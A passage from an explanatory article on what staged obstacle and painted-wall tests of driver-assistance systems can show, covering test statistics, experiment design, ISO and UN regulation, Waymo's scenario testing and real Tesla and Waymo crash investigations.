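
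### Undetected, too late or badly planned

A failed run can have at least three causes, each needing a different fix. The software may have missed the obstacle, detected it too late for the car's speed, or detected it in time but planned a poor response.

The Leapmotor's failure to slow down before hitting the truck could mean that it did not detect the truck. But lidar would normally receive strong reflections from the back of a truck, so the software may have had the measurements and failed to act on them, as some research models did in the Fail2Drive simulations. Anomaly scoring would not necessarily help, since a truck is an ordinary object.

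The boar test is the clearest case of a late response. Electrek reports that the Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down fast enough. A car has little time to react to an animal running across a motorway, so even perfect recognition might not prevent a collision. A few other cars braked enough to make the impact minor, which a pass/fail table doesn't show.

Many cars appear to have planned badly. Electrek describes systems that swerved towards an occupied lane, then returned to their own lane and braked too late. These cars had evidently detected something, because they reacted. At 100 km/h, a car that needs 69 metres to stop and has exactly that much room will hit the obstacle at about 71 km/h if it starts braking one second late. Better obstacle detection would not have prevented such crashes, unless the sensors had missed the traffic in the next lane.

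The Xiaomi SU7's interrupted braking is harder to classify. The planner may have changed course, or the detector may have briefly lost the stopped car. Automatic emergency braking, which the car indicated was active, may also have conflicted with the driver assistance system. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the car's internal data.

Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety expert whom Dongchedi interviewed, blamed systems that learn from examples, few of which show rare situations. He argued that written rules would provide stronger safeguards. Rules could prevent some bad plans, such as swerving into an occupied lane. They help less when the software misses an obstacle, because a rule to stop for obstacles takes effect only after the software detects one.

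From January 2027, driver assistance systems in China will have to meet a national standard. The standard combines track tests, road trials and a review of the carmaker's documents, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The industry ministry began work on it in 2024, so Dongchedi's videos did not prompt it. An April draft also covered avoiding obstacles by crossing into another lane, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements*.

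The standard also sets requirements for data recording, which the ministry expects to help trace what happened in an incident, according to Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). If the records include what the software detected and when, investigators will be able to tell whether it failed to detect a truck or detected it and made a bad decision.

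## What a few staged runs can establish

A video of a car driving into a painted wall could support the claim that the car can fail this way, that it often fails at such a wall, or that it is worse than a car that stopped. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

### Possible, frequent or worse

One genuine crash proves that a failure is possible. Mark Rober's run showed this for Autopilot on one Model Y, and a later success by another car doesn't change that. A single stop proves very little, because even a car that hits the wall 19 times in 20 will sometimes stop.

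Estimating how often a car fails takes repeated runs. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
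|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer.

The calculation also applies to failures. A car that fails three times out of three has a failure rate of at least 37 per cent, with the same confidence. Kyle Paul's older Model Y failed all three runs in his second test, so it probably fails often at that wall, but three runs can't show whether it always does.

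A few runs of each car can reliably reveal only a large difference in how often they fail. If two cars make three runs each, one might fail every time while the other always stops. Even if the cars were equally likely to fail, that particular car would still have all three failures one time in 20. With five runs each and five failures, the figure is one in 252. Smaller differences need far more runs. If one car fails 10 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, a tester would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

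Even then, the result applies only to that scene. In simulations by Bulat and colleagues, the research model SimLingo needed the narrowest gap of any model to pass cleanly between a vending machine and street barriers (2.44 metres), but the widest to pass between two parked cars (3.38 metres). HiP-AD needed the widest gap at the barriers (2.85 metres), but only 2.51 metres between the parked cars. A tester who staged only one of these scenes would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a tester who staged only the other.

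### Ten runs on one afternoon

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs at one wall on one afternoon share the same print, road surface, weather and software. Suppose that on a third of days the light makes the picture blend into the scenery and the car hits the wall, and that on all other days it stops. If a tester does ten runs on a single day, there is a two-in-three chance that the car stops every time. The tester would then put the failure rate below 26 per cent when it is really 33. If the ten runs were on ten randomly chosen days, the chance of the car stopping every time would be less than 2 per cent.

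Repeating a run without changing anything mainly tests whether the software behaves consistently, and it often does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo ran its whole set of simulated collision tests about ten times with the same software. The collision score for a group of scenes rarely changed by more than 1.5 per cent. Even the CARLA runs in which Bulat and colleagues got two different outcomes were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged.

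To learn how a car handles painted walls in general, a tester has to change the wall, the road and the light between runs. The right value of *n* is closer to the number of separate walls and days than to the number of runs.

### What a tester needs to identify the cause

To show that a picture caused a crash, a tester has to change the picture and keep everything else the same. For a printed wall, the obvious control is a plain wall of the same size and material in the same place.

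Bulat and colleagues used this method to test whether the type of obstacle affects how a model drives. They placed 14 roadside objects, one at a time, at the edge of a simulated lane, each sticking out half a metre and leaving about 8 metres of free road. The research model TFv6 passed 12 of the objects cleanly on every run. It did not pass the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, on two out of three runs each. The available space never changed, so something about the objects, such as shape or appearance, probably made the difference. Three runs per object are too few to show how large the effect is.

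Testers also have to check that the scene matches the plan. Seven of the 23 objects that Bulat and colleagues considered seemed suitable until they tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road in the simulator. In physical tests, a foam wall can flap in the wind, and a dummy can start moving late. Testers should decide before the first run which faults will disqualify a run. Otherwise, they may find faults mainly in the runs whose results they dislike.

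The record of each run should include the software version, the hardware, the speed, the distance at which braking began, any use of the pedals or steering wheel, and whether the driving system was on. Such a record would have settled most of the arguments about Rober's video.

The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance and publish all of them. If a car fails 20 per cent of the time, a tester who films five takes has a 67 per cent chance of recording at least one failure, and ten takes raise this to 89 per cent. Someone who wants to defend a car that fails 80 per cent of the time has the same chance of recording at least one stop in five takes. Both videos could be genuine. A selected failure proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

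Ideally, the tester has no stake in the result. Otherwise, the carmaker and its critic can agree on the scenes and scoring beforehand and have someone else drive.

### A better painted-wall test

Paul's tests didn't show whether the newer Teslas stopped because of their hardware or their software, and neither he nor Rober used a plain wall for comparison. A larger test of Tesla's driver assistance could separate the effects of the picture on the wall, the hardware and the software.

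It would need a foam wall that a car can safely drive through, and four versions of the scene:

- an empty road;
- a plain grey wall;
- a wall with a photograph of the road cut into squares and shuffled, so that it has the same colours but no longer looks like a road;
- a wall with the intact photograph.

It would also need three Model Ys: one with Hardware 3 and version 12 of FSD, one with Hardware 4 and version 12, and one with Hardware 4 and version 13. Comparing the two cars with version 12 would show the effect of the hardware, and comparing the two with Hardware 4 would show the effect of the software.

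Each car would run each version of the scene once a day, in random order, on ten days at several sites, for a total of 120 runs. The order would be random because if one car always ran at dusk, its result might be due to the light. The system would have to be on at least 180 metres before the wall, which is ten seconds away at 40 mph. A trained driver would not touch the pedals until the car had stopped or gone through the foam.

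| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A car stops at the grey and shuffled walls but hits the intact photograph | The picture of a road misled it |
| A car stops at the grey wall but hits both printed walls | The colours or texture of the print matter, whether or not they form a road |
| A car hits all three walls | The software has trouble with walls in general |
| A car also brakes on the empty road | Some of its stops at the walls may be false alarms |
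| With version 12, only the Hardware 3 car hits the photograph | The cameras or the computer make the difference |
| The Hardware 4 car hits the photograph with version 12 but not with version 13 | The software makes the difference |

Ten runs of each kind are enough to reveal large effects. If a car stopped at the grey wall every time and hit the photograph every time, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. But a car that stopped ten times out of ten could still have a failure rate of 26 per cent, so the test could not show that it was reliable.

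The hardest part would probably be finding a Hardware 4 car that still runs version 12, because Tesla updates its cars over the internet and owners cannot normally reinstall an earlier version. The two generations of hardware may also run different models under the same version number. In that case, only Tesla could fully separate the effects of the hardware from those of the software.

A follow-up could measure how convincing the picture has to be. Bulat and colleagues change one measured quantity in steps, such as the width of a gap, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

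*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*x* − *x**))).

In a wall test, *x* could be the contrast of the photograph, from plain grey to full strength, and *P* the probability that the car hits the wall. The car hits the wall half the time at *x**, and *β* describes how sharply *P* changes around that point. Such a threshold is harder to measure than a single pass or fail. After 36 runs between the parked cars, the researchers could say only that TFv6 began to attempt the gap at a width between 2.59 and 3.06 metres.

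### Triggering conditions

Carmakers cannot stage every scene, so they need a method for choosing. The main international standard for this is ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. In the standard's terms, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off such a hazard.

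In a painted-wall test, the picture is the triggering condition. More ordinary triggering conditions include low sun, spray and reflective clothing. The underlying weakness the picture exposes might be software that relies on perspective to judge distance.

The standard requires developers to test the hazardous scenes they know about and to keep looking for ones nobody has thought of yet. A single crash in a staged test can reveal an unknown hazard, even though it is poor evidence of frequency. The carmaker must then consider how often the condition occurs on real roads and how much harm it could do, and could reasonably give low sun a higher priority than painted walls.

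A related standard, ISO 34502, covers the targets a system has to meet. As Kusano and colleagues describe it, a developer can set a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour per hour of driving, or require the system to prevent any crash that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent.

### Waymo's model driver

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests rely mainly on a model driver. They cover urgent situations that another road user causes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Waymo's engineers list combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features, then check the list against records of human crashes and their own test drives.

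Waymo's engineers usually build a scene by acting it out on a closed track while a Waymo car records it with its sensors. They use people as the other road users at a safe distance, and mannequins in the more dangerous roles. They can then change positions or speeds in simulation until a collision is likely, and test each new version of the software on the modified scene. For scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well.

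The model driver, NIEON, represents someone who is sober and always watching the danger. Its reaction time comes from data on real drivers, and is shorter when a situation becomes dangerous quickly. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent for the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo's software has to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in every group of similar scenes.

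Waymo avoids using too many scenes where NIEON easily avoids a crash or cannot avoid one, because they would not separate a good driver from a poor one. A painted wall would be hard to include because the engineers would first need to know when an attentive human would notice it, which nobody has measured.

Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software on more than 13,000 scenes, 48 per cent of which included pedestrians or cyclists. It also ran about 70 scenes with mannequins on a track to check that the simulator did not predict fewer collisions than actually occurred.

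Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, report that the software met the standard. They do not give the number of collisions, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it did so. The method also lets the company use its judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenes, a new version had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Waymo kept the new version because it still met the standard and braked earlier and harder, whereas the old one had passed close to the pedestrian.

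Even this large collection had gaps. The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road, and 106 of them, or 25 per cent, involved situations that the collection did not cover. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added new scenes for them. Waymo had years of driving data and still missed a quarter of such events, so a YouTuber's six scenes will miss far more.

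The 13,000 scenes also cannot give a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight them by how often they occur. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls the programme "just one example" of the company's scenario-based testing.

### The UN rules

Governments must decide whether a system is safe enough without access to years of a company's data. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without supervision until they ask the driver to take over (SAE Level 3). The United Nations says the regulation has been in force since January 2021. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

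The regulation from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees these rules, requires track tests and a drive in real traffic. The approval authority chooses the routes and time of day for the road test, and it can add scenes to the required minimum. Nobody may alter or remove the recorded data, even if the car crashes. The assessors must also check for braking without cause, which the painted-wall tests did not do.

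The road test normally lasts about 15 hours, and 16 hours are enough if all the mandatory scenes have occurred. By the same arithmetic as before, a car that drives for 16 hours without a dangerous failure could still average one about every five hours (3/16 per hour). The test can therefore expose a bad system, but passing it doesn't show that a system is safe enough. The European Union requires makers of automated driving systems to supplement the tests with documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

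A newer UN regulation on automated driving systems in general relies even less on fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation depends more on how the company manages safety, its written argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after launch than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". According to UN News (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the maker must support this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads.

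As of late 2026, this regulation is not yet in force. UN members voted for it in June, and the United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the likely date is the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote, but the formal notice is more reliable.

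According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the United States, Canada and China backed the same rules under a separate agreement that does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not apply to Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

### Tuning to a known test

If carmakers know exactly which scenes a test contains, they can improve their cars in those scenes without making them much safer elsewhere. A score can also mislead without any cheating. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its software on a ten-run test, and each version really passes half the time. There is a 68 per cent chance that at least one version will pass eight or more runs. If the company releases that version and advertises its score, it will overstate the car's ability, because the version still passes only half the time.

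Crash testing provides good evidence that carmakers tune cars to particular tests, though there is no well-documented case of one tuning driver assistance to a particular staged test. For several years, IIHS tested what happens when a front corner of a car hits a barrier, but only on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there too. Volkswagen went much further, admitting in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test.

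The nearest evidence from staged tests is the Honda that hit the dummy in a reflective jacket, despite the car's good IIHS night rating. But the car could also have hit the dummy because the software's training images included few reflective jackets.

Fixed tests are still worth keeping. Kusano and colleagues point out that if the scenes change with each release, it is hard to tell whether the software has improved. Buyers comparing two cars have the same problem. Tuning a car for a test can also be useful. If a carmaker improves a car's braking because a test includes a child stepping out from behind a parked car, the change will also protect some real children.

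Organisers can make a test comparable between cars without making it completely predictable. They could publish the type of scene and the ranges of speed, clothing and lighting, then draw the exact values by lot on the day and use them for every car. In April 2026 SAE proposed something similar for the new UN regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal would let assessors ask for scenes missing from the maker's evidence, or for variations on scenes the maker had already tested. A European Commission proposal from the same month, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors stage confirmatory tests at or beyond the limits of the conditions the system is designed for. Neither proposal has been adopted.

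Testers could also measure how far a car has been tuned to the published scenes by adding unpublished ones, much as Fail2Drive does for research models with its matched pairs. If a production car passed 95 per cent of the published scenes but only 60 per cent of equally difficult unpublished ones, the 35-point gap would suggest how much of its score was specific to the published scenes.

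## Do staged failures happen on real roads?

How much a failure matters on real roads depends on how often cars meet the scene (*f*), how likely a car is to fail in it (*p*) and how much harm an average failure does (*h*):

risk = *f* × *p* × *h*.

A staged test estimates only *p*. The table shows why that is not enough, using invented numbers for a billion miles of driving.

| Scene | Encounters | Chance of failure | Failures | Serious injuries per failure | Serious injuries |
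|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted wall | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Slow vehicle ahead in thick fog | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Shadow that may trigger braking | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |

In this example, the car fails every time it meets the wall but only once in every 1,000 times it meets fog. Fog still causes 800 times as much harm because cars meet it far more often.

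With driver assistance, *p* is the chance that the system fails multiplied by the chance that the driver then fails to correct it. If the system misses a stopped truck once in 100 encounters and the driver catches 99 of every 100 misses, one encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash. A tester who keeps his feet off the pedals measures only the chance that the system fails.

Nobody has good figures for *f* in most of the staged scenes, but crash investigations and recalls show which of the failures have happened outside a test, and sometimes whether the cause was the same.

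### Trailers and barriers

The best-known real counterpart to the painted wall is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the car went under the side of the trailer. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver.

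Tesla suggested at the time that the white side of the trailer had been hard to distinguish from a bright sky, but the official findings favour a different explanation. If Tesla was right, the crash would closely resemble a painted-wall failure, because the trailer would have blended into the scene behind it.

According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car's automatic emergency braking worked only if the camera and the radar agreed. The camera's software was trained on many pictures of the rear ends of vehicles, so it did not classify the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path. Both limitations applied whatever the trailer's colour.

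Track tests support this account. NHTSA drove a Model S and a Mercedes C300 at a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed their path, and neither car responded effectively. Both avoided most collisions with a target vehicle ahead in the same lane. None of the dozen carmakers and several suppliers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. An industry research project had concluded in 2011 that these crashes were too hard to predict, and that braking for them might cause too many false alarms.

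NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that, with cruise control on, the Tesla could also brake for an unclassified object in its path, but again only if both sensors detected it. The car recorded no sign that it had detected anything.

The mechanism of the Florida crash therefore matches the tests with unfamiliar objects better than the painted-wall test. The trailer had no misleading picture on it, and a witness told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem. As in the wall test, though, the car drove at full speed into something large, solid and in plain view.

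The crash also involved a kind of human failure that the staged tests leave out. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds, during which the car covered about 230 metres. At 74 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 95 metres to stop. The truck did not block the lane the whole time, but an attentive driver could have begun to slow down as it turned. The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods.

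A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a Tesla that hit the side of a trailer that was crossing the road at about 11 mph. The Tesla went underneath and lost its roof, like the car in 2016. Its newer driving system evidently still had the weakness exposed by the earlier crash.

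A crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 was closer in layout to a wall test. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that Autopilot steered a 2017 Tesla out of its lane and into the marked wedge of road between the motorway and an exit. At the end of the wedge, the car hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects the end of a concrete barrier. The NTSB found that the collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect an attenuator and did not detect this one. Here too the driver was not watching the road, probably because of a game on his phone.

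The Mountain View crash resembled a painted-wall test in that the car followed what it identified as a lane into a fixed obstacle. But the lane markings in Mountain View were real, and the car steered wrongly before it failed to brake. A car could pass every wall test and still make that steering error.

### Fog, glare and late warnings

A current US investigation is a closer match for Mark Rober's fog and water runs. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million Teslas with the FSD driver assistance system. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 based on four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026. In the one fatal crash, in November 2023, a Tesla hit a pedestrian.

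NHTSA says the problem is that glare, or something in the air such as fog or dust, degrades the camera image and the software does not detect this. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

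This has the same mechanism as Rober's fog and rain scenes, in that too little usable light from the obstacle reaches the camera, but the systems and obstacles differ (Rober used Autopilot and a dummy). The investigation also covers whether the car detects that its cameras are failing, which his video did not examine. For a supervised system, this may matter more than whether the car brakes, because a driver can usually slow down if warned five seconds before a hazard, but not if warned at the last moment.

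The staged glare test gave a misleadingly good result. Rober's Tesla stopped for the dummy in front of bright lights, but glare is one of the two conditions that NHTSA names. Low sun is much brighter than a headlamp and can scatter light across far more of the image, so stopping once in front of lamps was weak evidence that the car would stop when driving into a sunset.

Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare, but that claim needs independent testing.

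Nine crashes among millions of cars cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove on FSD in fog or glare. The true number of crashes is probably higher, since Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall, and added six more recent incidents for review. The case was apparently still open in September, since CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, published on 10 September, mentions the upgrade but no recall. The article also mentions a separate investigation of 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, which concerns traffic violations, including those in more than 50 reports, rather than poor visibility.

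### Braking for shadows and billboards

Drivers also report false alarms on real roads. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD had complained that their cars slowed suddenly on open roads. Without duplicates, there were about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 cars.

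A typical report described a car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is gentle braking (1.5 m/s²), but losing 20 mph in two seconds (4.5 m/s²) would alarm most passengers and the driver behind. NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car stopped completely or left its lane.

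Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. A shadow, like a projected pedestrian, is only a flat pattern of light and dark, so the mechanism may be the same as in the phantom experiments. The complaints don't establish this, because sunny roads with shadows are common and drivers who saw no obstacle would naturally look for something else to blame. Showing that shadows were responsible would require comparing the braking rate on shaded and unshaded stretches of the same road.

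NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data fitted the mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The radar may have been helping to reject objects that only the camera detected. This finding counts against the argument that removing radar reduces false alarms, although the radar's own false alarms at bridges may have fallen at the same time.

Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Two updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to address the problem may explain much of the decline. But NHTSA notes that complaints also rose when the problem was in the news, so part of the decline could reflect owners losing interest. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

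In the risk relation, *f* and *p* were high enough to annoy thousands of people, but *h* was close to zero. *h* is probably also close to zero when a projected figure makes a Tesla slow by 4 mph, at least if no one is following closely.

The evidence for real signs that mislead cars is weaker because it comes mainly from drivers' videos. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot slows for a billboard that includes a picture of a stop sign. A stop sign flashed in a television commercial stopped a Tesla on a closed road by nearly the same mechanism, but the billboard's picture did not flash and was not put there to mislead cars. In another video, from 2021, a Tesla follows a truck carrying traffic lights, and its screen fills with traffic lights that seem to fly towards the car. The detector correctly identified the lights, but they were not in use and did not govern the road. The car apparently drove on,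 so the error affected its display but not its braking.

### Waymo's gates, chains and towed truck

Driverless taxis have had similar failures, even with lidar. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after at least 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. The collisions injured no one, and Waymo had updated its cars before the recall.

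A closed gate is the nearest thing to a painted wall that a driverless car commonly meets, because it blocks a lane that otherwise continues. The cars that hit gates or chains were not deceived by a picture, so these crashes resemble the painted-wall test only in their outcome. The likely reasons for hitting a chain also differ, because lidar can miss it. If the lidar beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 15 metres, and a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between them. A wall returns hundreds of points and a gate also returns plenty, so a car that hits a gate has more probably misjudged what the points mean, as the research models did in the Fail2Drive simulations.

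Waymo's recall over the towed pickup that two of its cars hit is a better match for the tests with unfamiliar scenes, because the cars apparently mispredicted how a familiar object would move in an unfamiliar arrangement. The second car ran the same software and made the same mistake minutes after the first, which a second human driver might not have done. A scene that is rare across the country can therefore cause several crashes if it stays in one place on a busy road.

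### Pedestrian braking in crash statistics

Individual crashes can show that a failure mechanism exists, but testing whether track results predict what happens on roads requires statistical analysis of many crashes. There are enough crashes to attempt this for pedestrian AEB.

A simple comparison of crash rates could mislead, because people who buy cars with AEB may drive more carefully or in different places. One remedy is to compare two kinds of crash. Let *A* be the number of crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian, and *B* the number in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, which pedestrian AEB should not affect. The relative risk is then

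*R* = (*A*₁/*B*₁) / (*A*₀/*B*₀),

where 1 stands for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without it. If cars with AEB had 75 pedestrian crashes and 1,000 of the other kind, and cars without it had 100 and 1,000, *R* would be 0.75, a reduction of 25 per cent.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), analysed nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes reported to the police. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 25 to 27 per cent fewer such crashes than comparable cars without it. The reduction was 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent on lit roads in the dark. There was no evidence of a reduction on unlit roads in the dark, where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

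This roughly matches the track tests, which also found failures in the dark and at higher speeds. The agreement suggests that dummy tests capture real effects of darkness and speed. The missing benefit in the dark matters because about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen then, many of them away from street lights.

Other estimates of the average benefit are lower. Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall (2023) studied Swedish crashes and found an 8 per cent reduction that could have been due to chance, and no reduction in darkness. In 2025 PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, reported 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The three figures come from different groups of crashes and different cars, so they need not conflict. But a reader who knows only the 25 per cent figure probably overestimates the average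 system's benefit.

These comparisons pool good and poor systems, so they don't show whether cars with better test ratings have fewer crashes. If top-rated AEB prevented 30 per cent of pedestrian crashes and low-rated AEB prevented 20 per cent, a researcher would need about 880 pedestrian crashes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than Cicchino had in total. The statistics therefore support the tests' general findings about when AEB fails, but give much weaker support to a ranking of individual models.

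### Drivers and murals

Two news stories from 2026 that seemed to show people driving into painted tunnels are not good evidence that this happens. If people did make this mistake, a car that also made it would be no worse than a human driver in that respect.

On 3 May 2026 a car hit a mural of two large eyes on a wall near the entrance to Glasgow's Clyde Tunnel, and an ambulance took the driver to hospital. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… tunnel vision* first states that the driver had mistaken the mural for the tunnel, but then cites "online speculation" for the idea that a black pupil looked like the entrance. NDTV says only that he may have been confused. The police and fire service statements it quotes confirm the crash but not its cause.

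The car had left the road before it hit the wall, and illness, distraction or a mechanical fault can cause that. Many other drivers had passed the mural safely. If only 1,000 drivers a day passed it for a month, one confused driver would be a failure rate of 1 in 30,000.

The story from Monterrey, Mexico, matches the painted wall more closely but has even less support. *У Мексиці автомобіль врізався в намальований тунель* (Ханас, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports, based on a radio station's Facebook post, that a woman drove into a mural of Wile E. Coyote painting a tunnel. *Женщина врезалась в стену, спутав нарисованный тоннель с реальным* (АвтоВзгляд), a Russian report based on a television item, adds that she was 33 and driving a Kia, and that the police were looking for the painters. Neither cites a Mexican newspaper or a named police force, and photographs of a damaged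 car beside a mural are easy to stage or generate. The story should not count as evidence about human drivers until such a source confirms the crash.

People can mistake a flat picture for a real scene. Jalopnik's *Drivers Call Cops After Being Fooled By A Sticker* reports that several drivers in Macon, Missouri, called the police about a man standing in the open back of a moving trailer. The man, his boxes and the trailer's interior were all part of one large photograph on the closed doors.

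Geometry helps to explain why the sticker worked. Human eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so each has a slightly different view of anything nearby. From 40 metres behind the truck, a real man standing a metre inside the trailer would differ from a picture on its doors by only about 8 arcseconds (an arcsecond is a 3,600th of a degree). Few people can detect a difference that small. For a painted wall 60 metres away, with a point on it that seems to be 120 metres away, the difference is about 112 arcseconds. People with good stereo vision can detect differences less than half that size in the laboratory.

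An attentive driver therefore has more evidence against a painted road than against the sticker, and also has the motion cues that a moving camera has. Nobody has measured whether drivers would use that evidence in time. The callers in Missouri did not have to act quickly, and their false alarm led only to a few phone calls.

The human failures that matter most in the official reports are much more ordinary than being fooled by a picture. In the fatal Williston crash, the truck driver could see far enough down the road to spot the Tesla but turned across its path, and the Tesla's driver did not react to the truck in clear daylight.

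### What driverless-taxi crash rates can show

Waymo's taxis crash much less often than human drivers, according to the company's comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, crashes with serious injuries were about 90 per cent below the human level.

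Waymo's employees made these comparisons, which depend on assumptions about how many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported. But the difference in serious crashes is too large for those assumptions to explain easily, so it is evidence that Waymo's cars do well in situations they often encounter.

The same figures are weak evidence of how the cars handle rare deceptive scenes. If a car meets something like a painted wall once in 100 million miles on average, there is a 28 per cent chance that this never happened in 127 million miles. If the average is once in a billion miles, the chance is 88 per cent. Even if a taxi did meet such a wall and hit it, one extra crash would hardly change the overall crash rate. A fleet could therefore hit every painted wall it met and still have an excellent crash rate, because it would meet so few.

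A low crash rate also applies only to the cars and places that produced it. Waymo's taxis use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company chooses where they drive. Waymo's crash figures therefore can't be used to judge a supervised Tesla in fog, or Tesla's failures in fog to judge Waymo.

### Do painted walls matter?

Painted walls pose very little direct risk, because almost no one meets them on the road. The search for real cases found one unconfirmed story and one mural of a pair of eyes, and in both a person was driving. No official report describes an automated car that hit a wall because of a picture on it.

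Deliberate harm is an exception, because the frequency *f* in the risk relation is based on the assumption that scenes turn up by chance. Someone who knew that a popular car could not detect a painted panel could put one on a road that thousands of those cars use. But that person could also drop concrete blocks on an unlit road, which would take less skill and endanger every driver. Painted walls therefore probably add little to the existing means of causing a crash.

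The opposing view is that the wall exposes a general weakness that also causes crashes in ordinary scenes. If so, the relevant risk is the sum of *f* × *p* × *h* over all the scenes the weakness affects, which could be large even though walls contribute almost nothing. The trailers, the attenuator and the gates give this view some support. In each case an automated system failed to stop for a large solid object, and a car that reliably measured how much empty road was ahead would have stopped.

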